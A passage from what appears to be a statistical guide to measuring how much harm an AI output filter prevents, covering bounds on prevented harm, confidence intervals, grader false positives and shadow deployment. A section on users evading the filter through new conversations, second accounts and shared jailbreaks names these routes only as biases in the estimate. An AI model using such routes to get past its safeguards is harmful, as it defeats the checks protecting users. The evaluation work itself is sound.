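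A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. The usual interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower bound to 1.96 above the estimated upper bound, which gives 256 to 439 prevented harms per million. This interval has a 95% chance of containing the whole range between the true bounds, but the company only needs it to contain θ, which is a single number in that range.

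Suppose θ is 300, the true lower end. The confidence interval misses θ if its lower limit is above 300, but its upper limit will practically never fall below 300. The company can therefore allow the full 5% chance of error on the lower side, which takes 1.645 standard errors. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit if θ is 400, and a value in the middle is even less likely to be missed. Covering the whole range would take 1.96 standard errors, because a miss at either end counts as a failure and each side is allowed only 2.5%. With the smaller multiplier, the interval is 263 to 433.

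The economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski worked out the general rule in 2004. The multiplier C solves

Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where w is the estimated distance between the two ends, s is the larger standard error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the ends coincide, C is 1.96, because either limit could then miss the same θ. In the running example the ends are about 4.5 standard errors apart and C is 1.645.

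The upper bound on the preventable share is 100% whatever the exact harm rates, so only the lower bound has a sampling error. The lower bound, 1 − h1/h0, is estimated at 75%, with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The company can be 95% confident that the filter would have prevented at least 70% of the harmful outputs in the unfiltered arm.

### How much traffic a rare harm requires

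The table shows the interval for tests of different sizes, assuming that each test happens to find exactly the true rates.

| Conversations per arm | Harmful found, off / on | 95% interval for θ, per million |
|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 40 / 10 | 183 to 505 |
| **1,000,000** | 400 / 100 | 263 to 433 |
| **10,000,000** | 4,000 / 1,000 | 288 to 410 |
| **Unlimited** | | 300 to 400 |

Most of the interval's width comes from sampling error when each arm has 100,000 conversations, but from the gap between the bounds themselves when each arm has ten million. More conversations cannot narrow that gap, so at that point the company would do better to look for useful covariates or examine what its filter rewrites.

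Precision depends almost entirely on the number of harmful conversations in the test. To estimate the lower bound on the preventable share to within 5 percentage points, the company needs about 480 harmful conversations with the filter off and 120 with it on. That requires 1.2 million conversations per arm at the harm rates in the example, and 12 million if harm is ten times rarer.

Published sample sizes can be far too small when harmful outputs are rare. In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data is needed to estimate Tian and Pearl's bounds on PNS, the quantity called θ here. For a margin of ±0.05, they recommend 1,921 experimental observations and another 1,921 from people who chose their own treatment, where an earlier method required 6,147. A margin of 0.05 is 50,000 per million, or 125 times the harm rate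 without the filter. An A/B test with 1,921 conversations would probably contain no harmful outputs.

Entering a smaller margin into the same formula leads to the opposite error, a sample size that is far too large. The formula uses the largest variance a rate can have, which occurs when the outcome happens half the time. For a margin of ±30 per million on the lower end, it gives over two billion conversations per arm, whereas the variance implied by the actual harm rates gives about 2.1 million. The formula is Cheng and colleagues' worst-case shortcut, which is unsuitable for a rare harm. Their general method avoids the problem because it takes the variance from the estimated probabilities.

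Switching the filter off exposes people to harm, so a company may want a small filter-off arm. If it leaves only 200,000 of two million conversations unfiltered, it should find about 80 harmful conversations with the filter off and 180 with it on, and the interval becomes 225 to 474. That is almost 50% wider than with equal arms, but the test produces 260 harmful conversations instead of 500.

### When there are too few harmful conversations for the usual formula

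The calculations above assume that chance errors follow a normal curve, which is reasonable for 400 harmful conversations but doubtful for ten. If a test found no harmful conversations among 100,000 filtered ones, a true rate of up to about 30 per million would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. The usual formula would give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the filter never lets harm through.

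Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, construct intervals whose coverage is guaranteed at any sample size. They put exact binomial limits on every probability that enters the bound, then take the least favourable combination. This makes the intervals wide in small samples. In a simulated investigation of an industrial reactor that shut down, the true bounds were about 0.30 apart. With 500 observations, the exact intervals were on average 0.55 wider than the true range and covered it in every simulation. An approximate method added only 0.10 but covered the range in 93.6% of simulations, slightly less often than it should. With 8,000 observations, the approximate method's coverage reached 95.7%, and the exact intervals still added nearly four times as much width.

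That simulation needed limits on 12 probabilities, but an A/B test without covariates needs only two. In the running example, Zhou and Sun's construction gives a preventable share of at least 65%, not far below the 70% from the usual approximate formula. With 100,000 conversations per arm, though, the construction gives only 27%, compared with 60% from the formula. Much of this gap arises because the construction allows for both harm rates being wrong in the worst direction at once.

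A company that wants only the preventable share can ignore the harmless conversations and get an almost exact answer with less work. In the smaller test, 10 of the 50 harmful conversations are in the filter-on arm. When the arms are the same size, each harmful conversation has a probability of h1/(h0 + h1) of being in that arm. The exact binomial upper limit on that probability is 31.6%, so h1/h0 is at most 0.46 and the preventable share is at least 54%.

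### Several conversations from one user

Harmful conversations are not independent if some users seek them out. This matters most when a company assigns whole users to an arm, because all of a persistent user's attempts are then in the same arm. To account for this, the company should calculate the standard error by squaring each user's number of harmful conversations, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If 400 harmful conversations come from 400 users, the standard error is still 20. If they come from 100 users with four each, it is 40. With the same pattern in the filter-on arm, the interval for θ widens from 263–433 to 226–466, as if the company had tested a quarter as much traffic.

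A single user can increase the standard error even more. If 300 users have one harmful conversation each and another user has 100, the standard error is about 101, and the normal curve no longer approximates the chance errors well.

In the running example, the company assigns each conversation separately, which spreads a user's attempts over both arms, so the usual formula is adequate for the traffic in the test. To apply the result to next month's users, however, the company still needs the calculation by user, because next month may bring more attackers or none. Ji, Lei and Spector (2026) make a similar adjustment in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, where they reanalyse a South African experiment with job seekers and group participants by assessment date.

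### Why noisy groups raise the lower end

The formula for the lower end is max(0, h0 − h1), and cutting off an estimate at zero raises its average. If a filter does nothing and both true harm rates are 400 per million, the true lower end is zero. With one million conversations per arm, the estimated difference is negative as often as it is positive, but the formula replaces every negative difference with zero. Over many such tests, the estimated lower end would average 11 harms prevented per million conversations.

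Without covariates, the company can avoid the problem by first calculating the confidence limit for h0 − h1, then replacing it with zero if it is negative. The bootstrap is a popular way to measure sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from one's own data, but Cheng and colleagues and Zhou and Sun both warn that the standard version can fail where two terms of a bound are equal. Cheng and colleagues expect exact ties to be rare, but one occurs whenever a filter does nothing, because h0 − h1 then equals zero, the other term in the bound.

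With covariates, the company replaces negative estimates with zero in every group, and the resulting errors add up. Take 500 topics of equal size, and suppose the filter removes three-quarters of the harm in each. The topics then add no information, and the true lower end is still 300 per million. In a test with one million conversations per arm, a topic has on average 0.8 harmful conversations with the filter off and 0.2 with it on. In about 37 topics, the company will by chance find one harmful conversation with the filter on and none with it off. The formula counts each of these topics as zero, as if the filter increased harm there, although the observed difference is minus one. Chance results like these raise the estimated lower end to 348 per million on average.

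If the company splits its traffic so finely that no two harmful conversations share a group, the estimated lower bound reaches 400, which is also the upper bound. The company would then report an exact number of prevented harms that it has no evidence for.

A prediction model can have the same effect as a fine split. Ji and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that offered some people in Virginia a free newspaper subscription and recorded whether they voted in 2006. They wanted to know what share of the people who would not have voted without the offer voted because of it, which is a probability of sufficiency. Turnout was only 2.9 percentage points higher among people who received the offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when they put predictions from two common machine-learning models, fitted with 43 covariates, into the formula, the lower bounds were 15.8% and 19.2%,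 which they considered implausible.

### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that removes most of this error. For the lower end of θ, it works as follows:

1. Divide the conversations at random into equal parts, for example five.
2. Set one part aside. Use the others to fit a model that predicts h0(x) and h1(x), and set a rule d(x) that equals 1 where the predicted harm rate is higher without the filter and 0 elsewhere.
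3. In the part set aside, give each conversation the value d(x) × [h0(x) − h1(x) + (1 − F)(Y − h0(x))/(1 − p) − F(Y − h1(x))/p]. Here Y is the observed outcome, p is the share of conversations assigned to the filter, and the rates are the model's predictions.
4. Average these values, repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the results.

This rotation is called *cross-fitting*. It prevents a chance cluster of harmful conversations from influencing the model and then counting as evidence for the model's predictions.

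The last two terms in the brackets correct the model's errors using the data set aside. Suppose the model predicts harm rates of 2% without the filter and 0.5% with it for some topic, a reduction of 1.5 points. In the data set aside, the rate without the filter is 3%, which exceeds the prediction by 1 point. Unfiltered conversations are half of the topic's conversations and the formula doubles their weight, so the estimated reduction rises by 1 point to 2.5, which matches the reduction in the data set aside. Statisticians derive such corrections from an estimate's *influence function*, which measures how much any one observation changes the result. For the preventable share, Zhang and colleagues also divide by h0 and correct for the error in estimating it.

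The correction cannot fix mistakes in the rule d, which may count a topic it should leave out or leave out one it should count. Zhang and colleagues limit these mistakes with a *margin condition*, which requires that few conversations have an effect close to zero. Formally, there must be positive constants c and γ such that, for every t above zero, the share of conversations with |h0(x) − h1(x)| ≤ t is at most c × t^γ. The upper bound needs a matching condition on |h0(x) + h1(x) − 1|.

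If each predicted rate is off by at most e, the rule can be wrong only for conversations where the true rates differ by 2e or less, and each mistake adds an error of at most 2e. By the margin condition, the share of such conversations is at most c × (2e)^γ, so the total error from these mistakes is at most c × (2e)^(1+γ). If γ is 1, halving e cuts this limit to a quarter. The limit then becomes negligible next to sampling error as long as e shrinks faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Random forests, neural networks and similar methods can often achieve this.

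Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated experiments in which the treatment hurt some people, running 1,000 at each setting and placing PN at different points between its bounds. At a sample size of 2,000, intervals that assumed monotonicity almost never contained the true PN, even when it lay at the lower bound. Those intervals were centred on the attributable fraction, which was below even the lowest possible PN because some covariate groups did worse with the treatment. The new method's intervals, which used Imbens and Manski's multiplier, contained the true PN about 95% of the time when it lay at either bound and more often when it lay between them. They were 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.13 for those that assumed monotonicity. In the same simulations, a regression that left out the interaction between treatment and covariates gave a badly biased lower bound, while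 a flexible combination of methods did not.

In the gargle trial, covariates narrowed the estimated range for the preventable share of sore throats by only 3.8%, 7.8% and 9.0% at the three time points. The confidence limits for the lower end of the range were 30%, 58% and 42%, 15 to 21 percentage points below the estimates. Only the 58% limit is above the 50% threshold for "more probable than not".

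Zhang and colleagues suggest that licorice may have made some patients' throats worse, because using covariates raised the estimated lower bound at all three times. This evidence is weak, because such small increases could easily be due to chance in a trial of 233 patients.

### Does the margin condition hold for AI traffic?

The condition was plausible for the gargles because licorice contains anti-inflammatory substances and sugar water does not, so most patients could expect some benefit. It is less plausible for chatbot traffic because most people ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets, where a harmful output is extremely unlikely with or without a filter.

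Suppose that in 99% of conversations both harm rates are below one per million. Then the effect is also below one per million in those conversations, and with γ = 1 the constant c must be at least 990,000. If the model's predictions are accurate to within 100 per million, the limit on the total error is about 40,000 per million, which is 100 times the harm rate without the filter, so the guarantee is useless. If the filter has exactly zero effect on some conversations, such as those it never flags, the condition fails for every choice of c and γ. Kallus uses a version that disregards effects of exactly zero, which solves that problem but not the one caused by the many tiny nonzero effects.

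The estimate can still be good when the guarantee fails. Wrongly counting or leaving out the recipe questions can hardly change the lower end, because they account for almost none of the harm. Topics with plenty of harm in both arms and nearly equal rates are a bigger concern for the company. An example is a kind of request that the filter almost always misses. In further simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that their method still worked under mild and moderate violations of the condition, but that coverage could fall below 95% under severe ones. They recommend coarser groups if the condition is in doubt, although these may widen the interval.

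### Choosing the groups first and counting afterwards

A company does not need the margin condition if it chooses the groups and calculates the reduction on separate data. It randomly splits the test data in half and uses the first half to choose, by any method, which groups to count. It then uses the second half to calculate the net reduction in those groups, and adds nothing for the others.

This gives a valid lower bound whichever groups the company picks. Let d be 1 for a conversation in a counted group and 0 for any other, and compare two quantities for each type of conversation:

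| Type of conversation | d × (Y(0) − Y(1)) | 1 if prevented harm, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevented harm** | d | 1 |
| **Induced harm** | −d | 0 |
| **Harmful either way** | 0 | 0 |
| **Harmless either way** | 0 | 0 |

The middle column never exceeds the right-hand column. Its average over all conversations therefore cannot exceed the average of the right-hand column, which is θ:

E[d(X) × (h0(X) − h1(X))] ≤ θ.

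The left side is a difference between two harm rates, and the second half of the data estimates it without bias because the company fixed d before looking at that half. The proof holds for any choice of d, so the choice affects only how much the company can claim. The bound is sharp if the company counts every group where the filter reduces harm and no group where it increases harm. Otherwise, the bound falls short by the total size of the effects in the groups the company misjudged, so misjudging a group with almost no effect barely lowers the bound.

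For the upper end, the company can likewise fix in advance whether to use h0(x) or 1 − h1(x) in each group, because both are valid upper limits on prevented harm. For a rare harm, it can use h0(x) in every group, which gives the same upper end as an analysis without covariates.

In the example with 500 topics, the company might count every topic unless the first half showed more harm with the filter than without it. It would wrongly drop about 6.5% of the topics by chance, and its estimated lower bound would average about 280. The true value is 300 and the naive formula gives 348, so the new estimate is closer, and it is too low rather than too high, which is the safer error for a lower bound.

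The method can give a tighter bound than an analysis without covariates, even though it estimates the bound from only half the data. In the earlier example with one badly served language, the first half has about a 98% chance of showing that the filter increases harm in that language. The company then counts only the other languages in the second half, which has 500,000 conversations per arm. It should find about 180 harmful conversations in those languages with the filter off and 15 with it on. This gives an estimated lower end of 330 per million, with a confidence limit of 284. The confidence limit is 263 if the company uses all its data but ignores language. The company wouldn't have to split the test if it took the list of languages from last quarter's experiment.

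Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers many other quantities that depend on both potential outcomes, and the confidence limit remains valid in large samples however inaccurate the model is. In the newspaper experiment, the two models that had produced lower ends of 15.8% and 19.2% now gave 0.3% and 0.0%. A third model, a regression, gave 3.8%, which is below the 5.6% obtained without covariates, so its rule must have been a poor one. To guard against poor rules, they evaluate several together and keep the tightest bound, with a wider margin of error to allow for the selection. The final range was 5.6% to 36.5%, with confidence limits of 0% and 41.2%, so the data don't establish that the subscription led anyone to vote. Covariates did lower the upper end from 96.6% to 36.5%, as one would expect for an outcome as common and predictable as voting.

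The company can use all of the data for counting by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. In the language example, this raises the confidence limit from 284 to about 298. It is then harder to prove that the limit is valid, because each half helps to choose the rule for the other. Ji and colleagues show that the limit remains valid if the rules approach a fixed rule as the data grow, even a bad one, or if they are so poor that the bound falls short by much more than the sampling error. They expect one of these conditions to hold in nearly every real case, and recommend the swap.

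Kallus's method also uses cross-fitting and an influence-function correction. It lets the company estimate the filter's effect in each group directly, instead of subtracting one predicted harm rate from another, which can help when topics differ much more in risk than in how well the filter works. If the company gets the effects wrong, the estimated bounds still err towards being too wide, as long as it knows the probability of assignment, as it does in any A/B test. Kallus relied on this when analysing the French job-seeker experiment with simple linear regressions. For the confidence intervals around the bounds, however, Kallus proves correct coverage only when the effects are estimated accurately enough under a margin condition. Ji and colleagues prove correct coverage even when the model is wrong, so their method is the better choice for a company that doubts its model.

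Both methods rely on the normal curve, so both need enough harmful conversations. With a fixed rule, the company can easily avoid this problem by using exact limits, because only two counts are involved. In the language example, where the counts are 180 and 15 harmful conversations, using exact limits on both lowers the confidence limit from 284 to about 260 per million.

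## What do labelling errors and users' reactions do to the result?

The confidence limits so far assume that every label is correct and that the filter setting in one conversation does not affect any other. People cannot read two million conversations, so a company has to label them with software, which makes mistakes. Users who run into the filter may also try again in a conversation assigned to the other arm.

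### How false positives swamp a rare harm

An automatic grader is usually a language model that reads a transcript and marks it as harmful or harmless. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations it marks as harmful. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations it marks as harmful.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In the running example, it produces these counts per million conversations:

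| | Truly harmful | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter off** | 400 | 360 | 500 | 860 |
| **Filter on** | 100 | 90 | 500 | 590 |

The filter actually prevents between 300 and 400 harms per million, but the company would calculate a range of 270 to 860. The lower bound on the preventable share would fall from 75% to 31%. Even a filter that stopped every harmful output would get a lower bound of 42%, because the 500 false positives would remain in the filter-on arm.

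False positives hardly affect the net reduction, because both arms have about 500 of them and they cancel. The net reduction falls from 300 to 270 only because the grader misses a tenth of the harm. The preventable share is a ratio, so the misses cancel but the false positives distort it. A grader with no false positives that caught one harmful conversation in five would report 80 in one arm and 20 in the other. The interval for θ would be 60 to 80 per million, which is far too low, but the preventable share would still be at least 75%.

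In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the items marked as violations are marked wrongly. Pinterest therefore designs its grading prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

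Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. Hu and colleagues checked theirs against human labels on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset in which 13% of prompts are toxic. The grader had a precision of 0.836 (the share of marked prompts that were toxic), a sensitivity of 0.878 and an accuracy of 96%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. With the same error rates, the company in the running example would count about 26,500 harmful conversations with the filter off and 26,300 with it on. The lower bound on the preventable share would be 1%, which is within chance error of zero. The false-positive rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, which probably contains fewer borderline cases than ToxicChat. But Hu and colleagues also applied the grader to responses, where its error rates are unknown because they validated it only on prompts.

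Low sensitivity creates a different danger, which is that a grader may report no harm when some occurred. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions, which recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. A report of no defects from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate. If there were truly no harm in the filter-on arm, a company would know θ exactly, because the filter could not have induced any. But the company can't assume there was none just because its grader found none.

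### Correcting for known error rates

If s is the grader's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the share of conversations it marks is

p = s × h + f × (1 − h),

where h is the true harm rate. Solving for h gives

h = (p − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. In the example, the correction turns 860 and 590 back into 400 and 100. The company can then apply the usual bounds.

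The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-positive rate, f. If the true rate is 0.05% but the company estimates 0.04%, the corrected counts are 511 and 211, and the lower bound on the preventable share is 59%. If it estimates 0.055%, the counts are 344 and 44, and the bound is 87%. If it estimates 0.06%, the corrected harm rate with the filter on is negative.

Estimating f to within a tenth of its value would require people to label about 770,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations. Having them read the 1,450 conversations that the grader marked and throw out the false positives takes far less work. This leaves 360 harmful conversations with the filter off and 90 with it on, and the lower bound on the preventable share returns to 75% without any estimate of f. Human review also removes chance variation in the number of false positives. The 95% interval for θ is about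 261 to 435 after review, compared with 230 to 454 from the formula even when both error rates are known exactly.

To get θ itself, the company still has to divide by the grader's sensitivity, and estimating that requires finding harmful conversations that the grader missed. Only 40 per million conversations in the filter-off arm are such misses. To find more violations, Pinterest samples items with high risk scores more often for labelling, then gives those items less weight in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times. Even with an elevenfold increase, people would have to read about 2,300 unmarked conversations for each miss they found.

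The shortage of harmful examples also limits other methods. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with PPI++, which estimates the rate from a human-labelled sample and uses the grader to make that estimate more precise. PPI++ was more stable in simulations with poor graders. But a random sample of 10,000 conversations from each arm would contain about four harmful ones with the filter off and one with it on, too few to estimate the rates reliably.

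Any interval must also allow for error in the estimates of s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for this and shows how to divide the human labelling between positive and negative examples to make the interval as short as possible.

Human reviewers also make labelling errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that imperfect human labels measure how often the grader agrees with the annotator, not how often it is right. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 500 false positives in each arm, the counts rise to 385 and 115, and the lower bound on the preventable share falls to 70%. Pinterest takes the majority of three human labels when it validates its grader.

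Some companies cannot check their grader on real traffic. Hu and colleagues passed 150,454 production inputs through two filter arrangements, but privacy and legal rules barred anyone from reading them. The grader found harm in 0.0785% of the responses shown under one arrangement and 0.0798% under the other, a difference of about two responses. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for well over half of the harm found under each arrangement.

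### When the grader errs differently in the two arms

The correction above uses the same s and f for both arms, but a filter changes the text that the grader reads. Write s0 and f0 for the error rates with the filter off, and s1 and f1 for those with it on. For a rare harm, the apparent net reduction is then approximately

s0 × h0 − s1 × h1 + (f0 − f1).

The last term is the most serious problem because it does not shrink when harm is rare. Suppose the filter's refusal notices repeat part of the user's request, and the grader mistakes some of them for harmful answers. The filter flags 2,000 conversations per million. If the grader makes this mistake in 15% of them, it adds 300 false positives to the filter-on arm. The grader then marks 890 conversations as harmful in that arm and 860 in the other, so a filter that removes three-quarters of the harm appears to increase it.

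A larger test would only estimate the wrong value more precisely. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a similar example with a common outcome. A new version of a product raises the share of good responses by 2 percentage points, but the grader is 3 points less sensitive to good responses from that version, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Schultzberg proposes collecting human labels from both arms to estimate or bound the bias.

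An automatic grader can make more errors on one version of a model than on another. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that speeds up language models by running fewer of their internal components. According to the automatic grader, the share of harmful requests that one model answered rose by 18.4 percentage points under this method. Two people who did not know which version had written each response found a rise of 13.6 points. The faster version gave more partial answers, and the grader counted nearly all of those as harmful. A filter that rewrites responses could also produce many partial answers, and such a grader would then understate how much harm the filter prevents.

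The filter's own classifier is the worst choice of grader. Suppose the company counts a conversation as harmful whenever the classifier flags its output. It finds 2,000 such conversations per million with the filter off and none with it on, because the filter blocks every output the classifier flags. The company would conclude that the filter prevents 2,000 harms per million conversations and misses none, when it really prevents 300 to 400 and may miss 100. Pinterest uses its enforcement models' scores to decide what to sample, but never as labels.

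A grader similar to the filter could cause a milder version of the problem. In the public version of their system, Hu and colleagues tuned the rewriting prompts with a reward that gave 60% of the weight to passing the filter and 10% to an independent measure of harmlessness. A grader similar to the filter may rate the resulting rewrites as safer than they are.

A company should therefore estimate s and f separately for each arm, although this takes more human labels. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions and found that both graders judged one model's answers much more reliably than the other's. Applying one shared correction to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. But separate corrections can be too imprecise to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 human-checked examples per arm were too few for a precise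 corrected result. When it allowed the rate in each arm to be wrong by five percentage points, only one of its three comparisons kept a definite direction.

A filter that leaves unflagged conversations alone makes this easier. The grader reads the same kind of text in both arms except in the flagged conversations, so its error rates can differ only there. The company can have people label all 2,000 flagged conversations per million and the conversations in the filter-off arm that the filter would have flagged.

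### Users who look for a way around the filter

The A/B test is supposed to compare what happens when every conversation has the filter with what happens when none does. But both settings run at the same time during the test, so a user blocked by the filter may end up in the arm without it. Repeat use is common enough for this to matter. In the largest dataset that Kireyev studied, 93% of conversations came from network addresses that appeared more than once. Kireyev warns that grouping conversations by user corrects the standard errors but does not remove the effect of one conversation on another.

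The table assumes that the company first randomises by conversation, and shows whether a different unit would help.

| Reaction to a block | Effect on the estimate | By user | By account group | By time period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New conversation** | Too high | Helps | Helps | Helps unless users wait |
| **Second account** | Too high | No help | Helps if the links are right | Helps unless users wait |
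| **Shared jailbreak** | Either direction | No help | Helps if groups rarely communicate | Little help |
| **Another service** | Too high for total harm | No help | No help | No help |

Suppose that 100 of the 300 people whose harmful requests the filter blocks start a new conversation and ask again. About 50 of them land in the filter-off arm and get an answer, while the filter blocks the other 50 again. The filter-off arm now has 450 harmful conversations instead of 400, so the apparent net reduction is 350. The test caused the extra 50 harms by leaving the filter off for some conversations, but the estimate counts them as harms the filter prevented. If the filter had been on for everyone, it would have blocked all 100 retries, and the net reduction compared with a world without filters would have been 300.

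Assigning whole users to an arm solves this, because all of a user's retries then happen under the same setting. The company should then count harmful conversations per user. Blocked users start more conversations, so the harm rate per conversation could fall just because there are more conversations.

A person with a second account can still switch arms. To prevent that, the company can put accounts that share a device, payment method or network address in the same arm. Grouping strangers who share an office network only makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but failing to link one person's phone and laptop leaves some of the bias.

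Switching the filter on or off for everyone, for example by the day, blocks both routes until the setting changes. But a blocked user may come back the next day, which again moves harm into the unfiltered periods. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare. A 60-day test that switches daily has only 60 independent units, however many conversations take place.

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, can spread from one user to thousands. People mostly search for ways past a filter when it blocks them. If only half the users have the filter, fewer people search than after a full launch, so the test makes the filter look better than it will be. But people without the filter can quickly learn which prompts the underlying model will answer. If they share those prompts and some also get past the filter, the test makes the filter look worse. The increase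 in searching probably matters more in the long run, because it continues after launch, whereas the unfiltered arm disappears. Randomising by country or by business customer limits the sharing, but there are few such groups and they differ a lot. Alternating by time period does little to limit it, since a published jailbreak is still available in the next period.

Users who move to another service do not bias the count of harmful outputs on the company's own product. If 100 of the 300 blocked users get the same answer from a competitor, the filter still prevents 300 harmful outputs on the company's product, but only 200 overall. The company cannot detect this however it assigns users, because it does not see what they do elsewhere, so it should describe θ as harm prevented on its own service.

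### When nobody should go without the filter

In the running example, the filter-off arm produces 300 more harmful outputs than it would with the filter on. A company might accept that for insults, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. Kireyev makes a similar point about testing a model's refusals, which would mean deliberately answering risky prompts the model would otherwise refuse.

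Kireyev's comparison of refused and answered prompts needs no such experiment because models refuse partly at random. A company cannot use this method to replace an unfiltered arm, because an input filter normally makes the same decision each time it is given the same prompt, and an output filter's decision changes only when the response does.

The usual compromise is to compare a weaker setting with a stronger one. Then h0 is the harm rate under the weaker setting, and θ is the share of conversations that would be harmful under the weaker setting and harmless under the stronger one. The preventable share is also measured relative to the weaker setting, so it can be much smaller. In the benchmark that Hu and colleagues used, blocking both inputs and responses prevented 74% of the harm that occurred with no filter. Compared with blocking inputs alone, it cut the harm rate from 1.28% to 0.96%,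 a preventable share of 25%. If a company reported the 25% without naming the comparison, its system would seem much less effective than it is.

An older estimate can sometimes supply the missing comparison with no filter. Suppose an earlier test found that the standard setting leaves 25% of the unfiltered harm, and a new test finds that a strict setting leaves 40% of the harm that the standard setting leaves. The strict setting then leaves 10% of the unfiltered harm, so its preventable share is at least 90%. This is valid only if the traffic and the underlying model have not changed much since the earlier test. A new model may, for example, refuse many requests that the old one answered.

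The company could also leave the filter off only for milder categories of harm, and keep a small random share of that traffic unfiltered after launch to track changes. This wouldn't give an estimate for the severe categories, where the filter may work much better or much worse. The company could compare two filter settings for those categories, or run a stricter filter in shadow deployment.

### Has anyone published an on/off test?

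No AI developer seems to have published a research paper reporting a randomised test that switched a safety filter on and off for live users. Published comparisons mostly use fixed sets of prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, sent 720 harmful prompts to a model with and without an input filter. The model answered 527 of them without the filter and 17 with it, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. These figures measure the filter's effect on prompts from two public benchmarks. They don't give h0 or h1 for real traffic, and they don't include users' reactions to the filter, such as rephrasing a prompt or opening a second account.

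Pinterest comes closer, because it measures rule-breaking content in live A/B tests of its ranking and filtering. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explains that running a language-model grader separately for every experiment is impractical and leaves many small differences between arms statistically insignificant. Pinterest instead uses a daily labelled sample to learn how much risk goes with each score from a cheaper model, and applies that relationship to all its experiments. An AI company could copy the method, but it would have to check that a given score means the same risk in both arms, because rewriting could lower a response's score without making it safer.

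## Can running the same traffic with and without the filter give the answer directly?

An A/B test runs each conversation under only one setting. Medical trials can't avoid this limit, because a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it, but software companies often can. A company can store what its model wrote before the filter changed it, or rerun the same request with the filter off. It may then see both outcomes for the same conversation, which would let it count prevented harms instead of only bounding their number.

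### Reading the draft

An output filter may wait for the model's complete response, the *draft*, and then show, block or rewrite it. If the filter had been off, the user would have received the draft. A reviewer can therefore learn Y(0) by reading the draft and Y(1) by reading what the user received.

The draft also qualifies as a covariate, because the model finishes it before the filter acts. Write D for the draft. If D is harmful, h0(D) is 1, and the lower and upper bounds on prevented harm both equal 1 − h1(D). If D is harmless, h0(D) is 0 and both bounds are zero. The bounds meet for every draft, so θ is a single number:

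θ = E[h0(D) × (1 − h1(D))].

This is the share of all responses where the draft was harmful and the user received something harmless. Kallus's identification theorem applies here without assuming anything about induced harm.

Suppose every conversation in the running example has one response. The log of flags showed that the filter might have caused the harm in 15 conversations per million. Reviewers read the drafts in those 15 and find that 10 were already harmful and 5 were not. The filter therefore caused 5 harms per million conversations and prevented 305.

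The company could estimate θ without a filter-off arm. Reviewers would read the 2,000 drafts flagged per million conversations, find 315 harmful ones, and subtract the 10 that stayed harmful after a rewrite, leaving 305. With one million filtered conversations, the 95% interval for θ would be about 271 to 339, compared with 263 to 433 from the A/B test, which used twice as many conversations.

Some filters leave no complete draft to read. An input filter blocks the request before the model answers, and an exchange classifier can stop the response partway. The company can let the model finish in the background without showing users the result, but it then has to store some dangerous text securely.

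### Why a flag rate is not a count of prevented harm

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment, logging its flags without acting on them, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage that used little compute read the model's internal activations and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that used more. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

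That figure alone doesn't determine how much harm the filter would prevent. The paper describes it as the share of production queries refused, whereas Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Acting on the flags would have prevented nothing if all the flagged queries were harmless, and 500 harmful answers per million queries if the model would have answered every flagged query harmfully. The filter also prevents nothing when it flags a dangerous query that the model would have refused anyway.

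Flag rates are also a poor guide to which of two filters protects better. Anthropic's previous system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier that followed it refused 0.038%. Yet paid attackers found about twice as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the older system. The filter that refused less traffic was apparently stronger, though the comparison is imperfect because the two systems guarded different models.

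To count the harms the filter would prevent, people have to read the responses it flags. If the filter is a hard block on complete responses, it would have prevented each flagged response that is harmful. Users still receive these responses during a shadow deployment, unless the company keeps an older filter active. In that case, the count covers only the harm that the older filter lets through.

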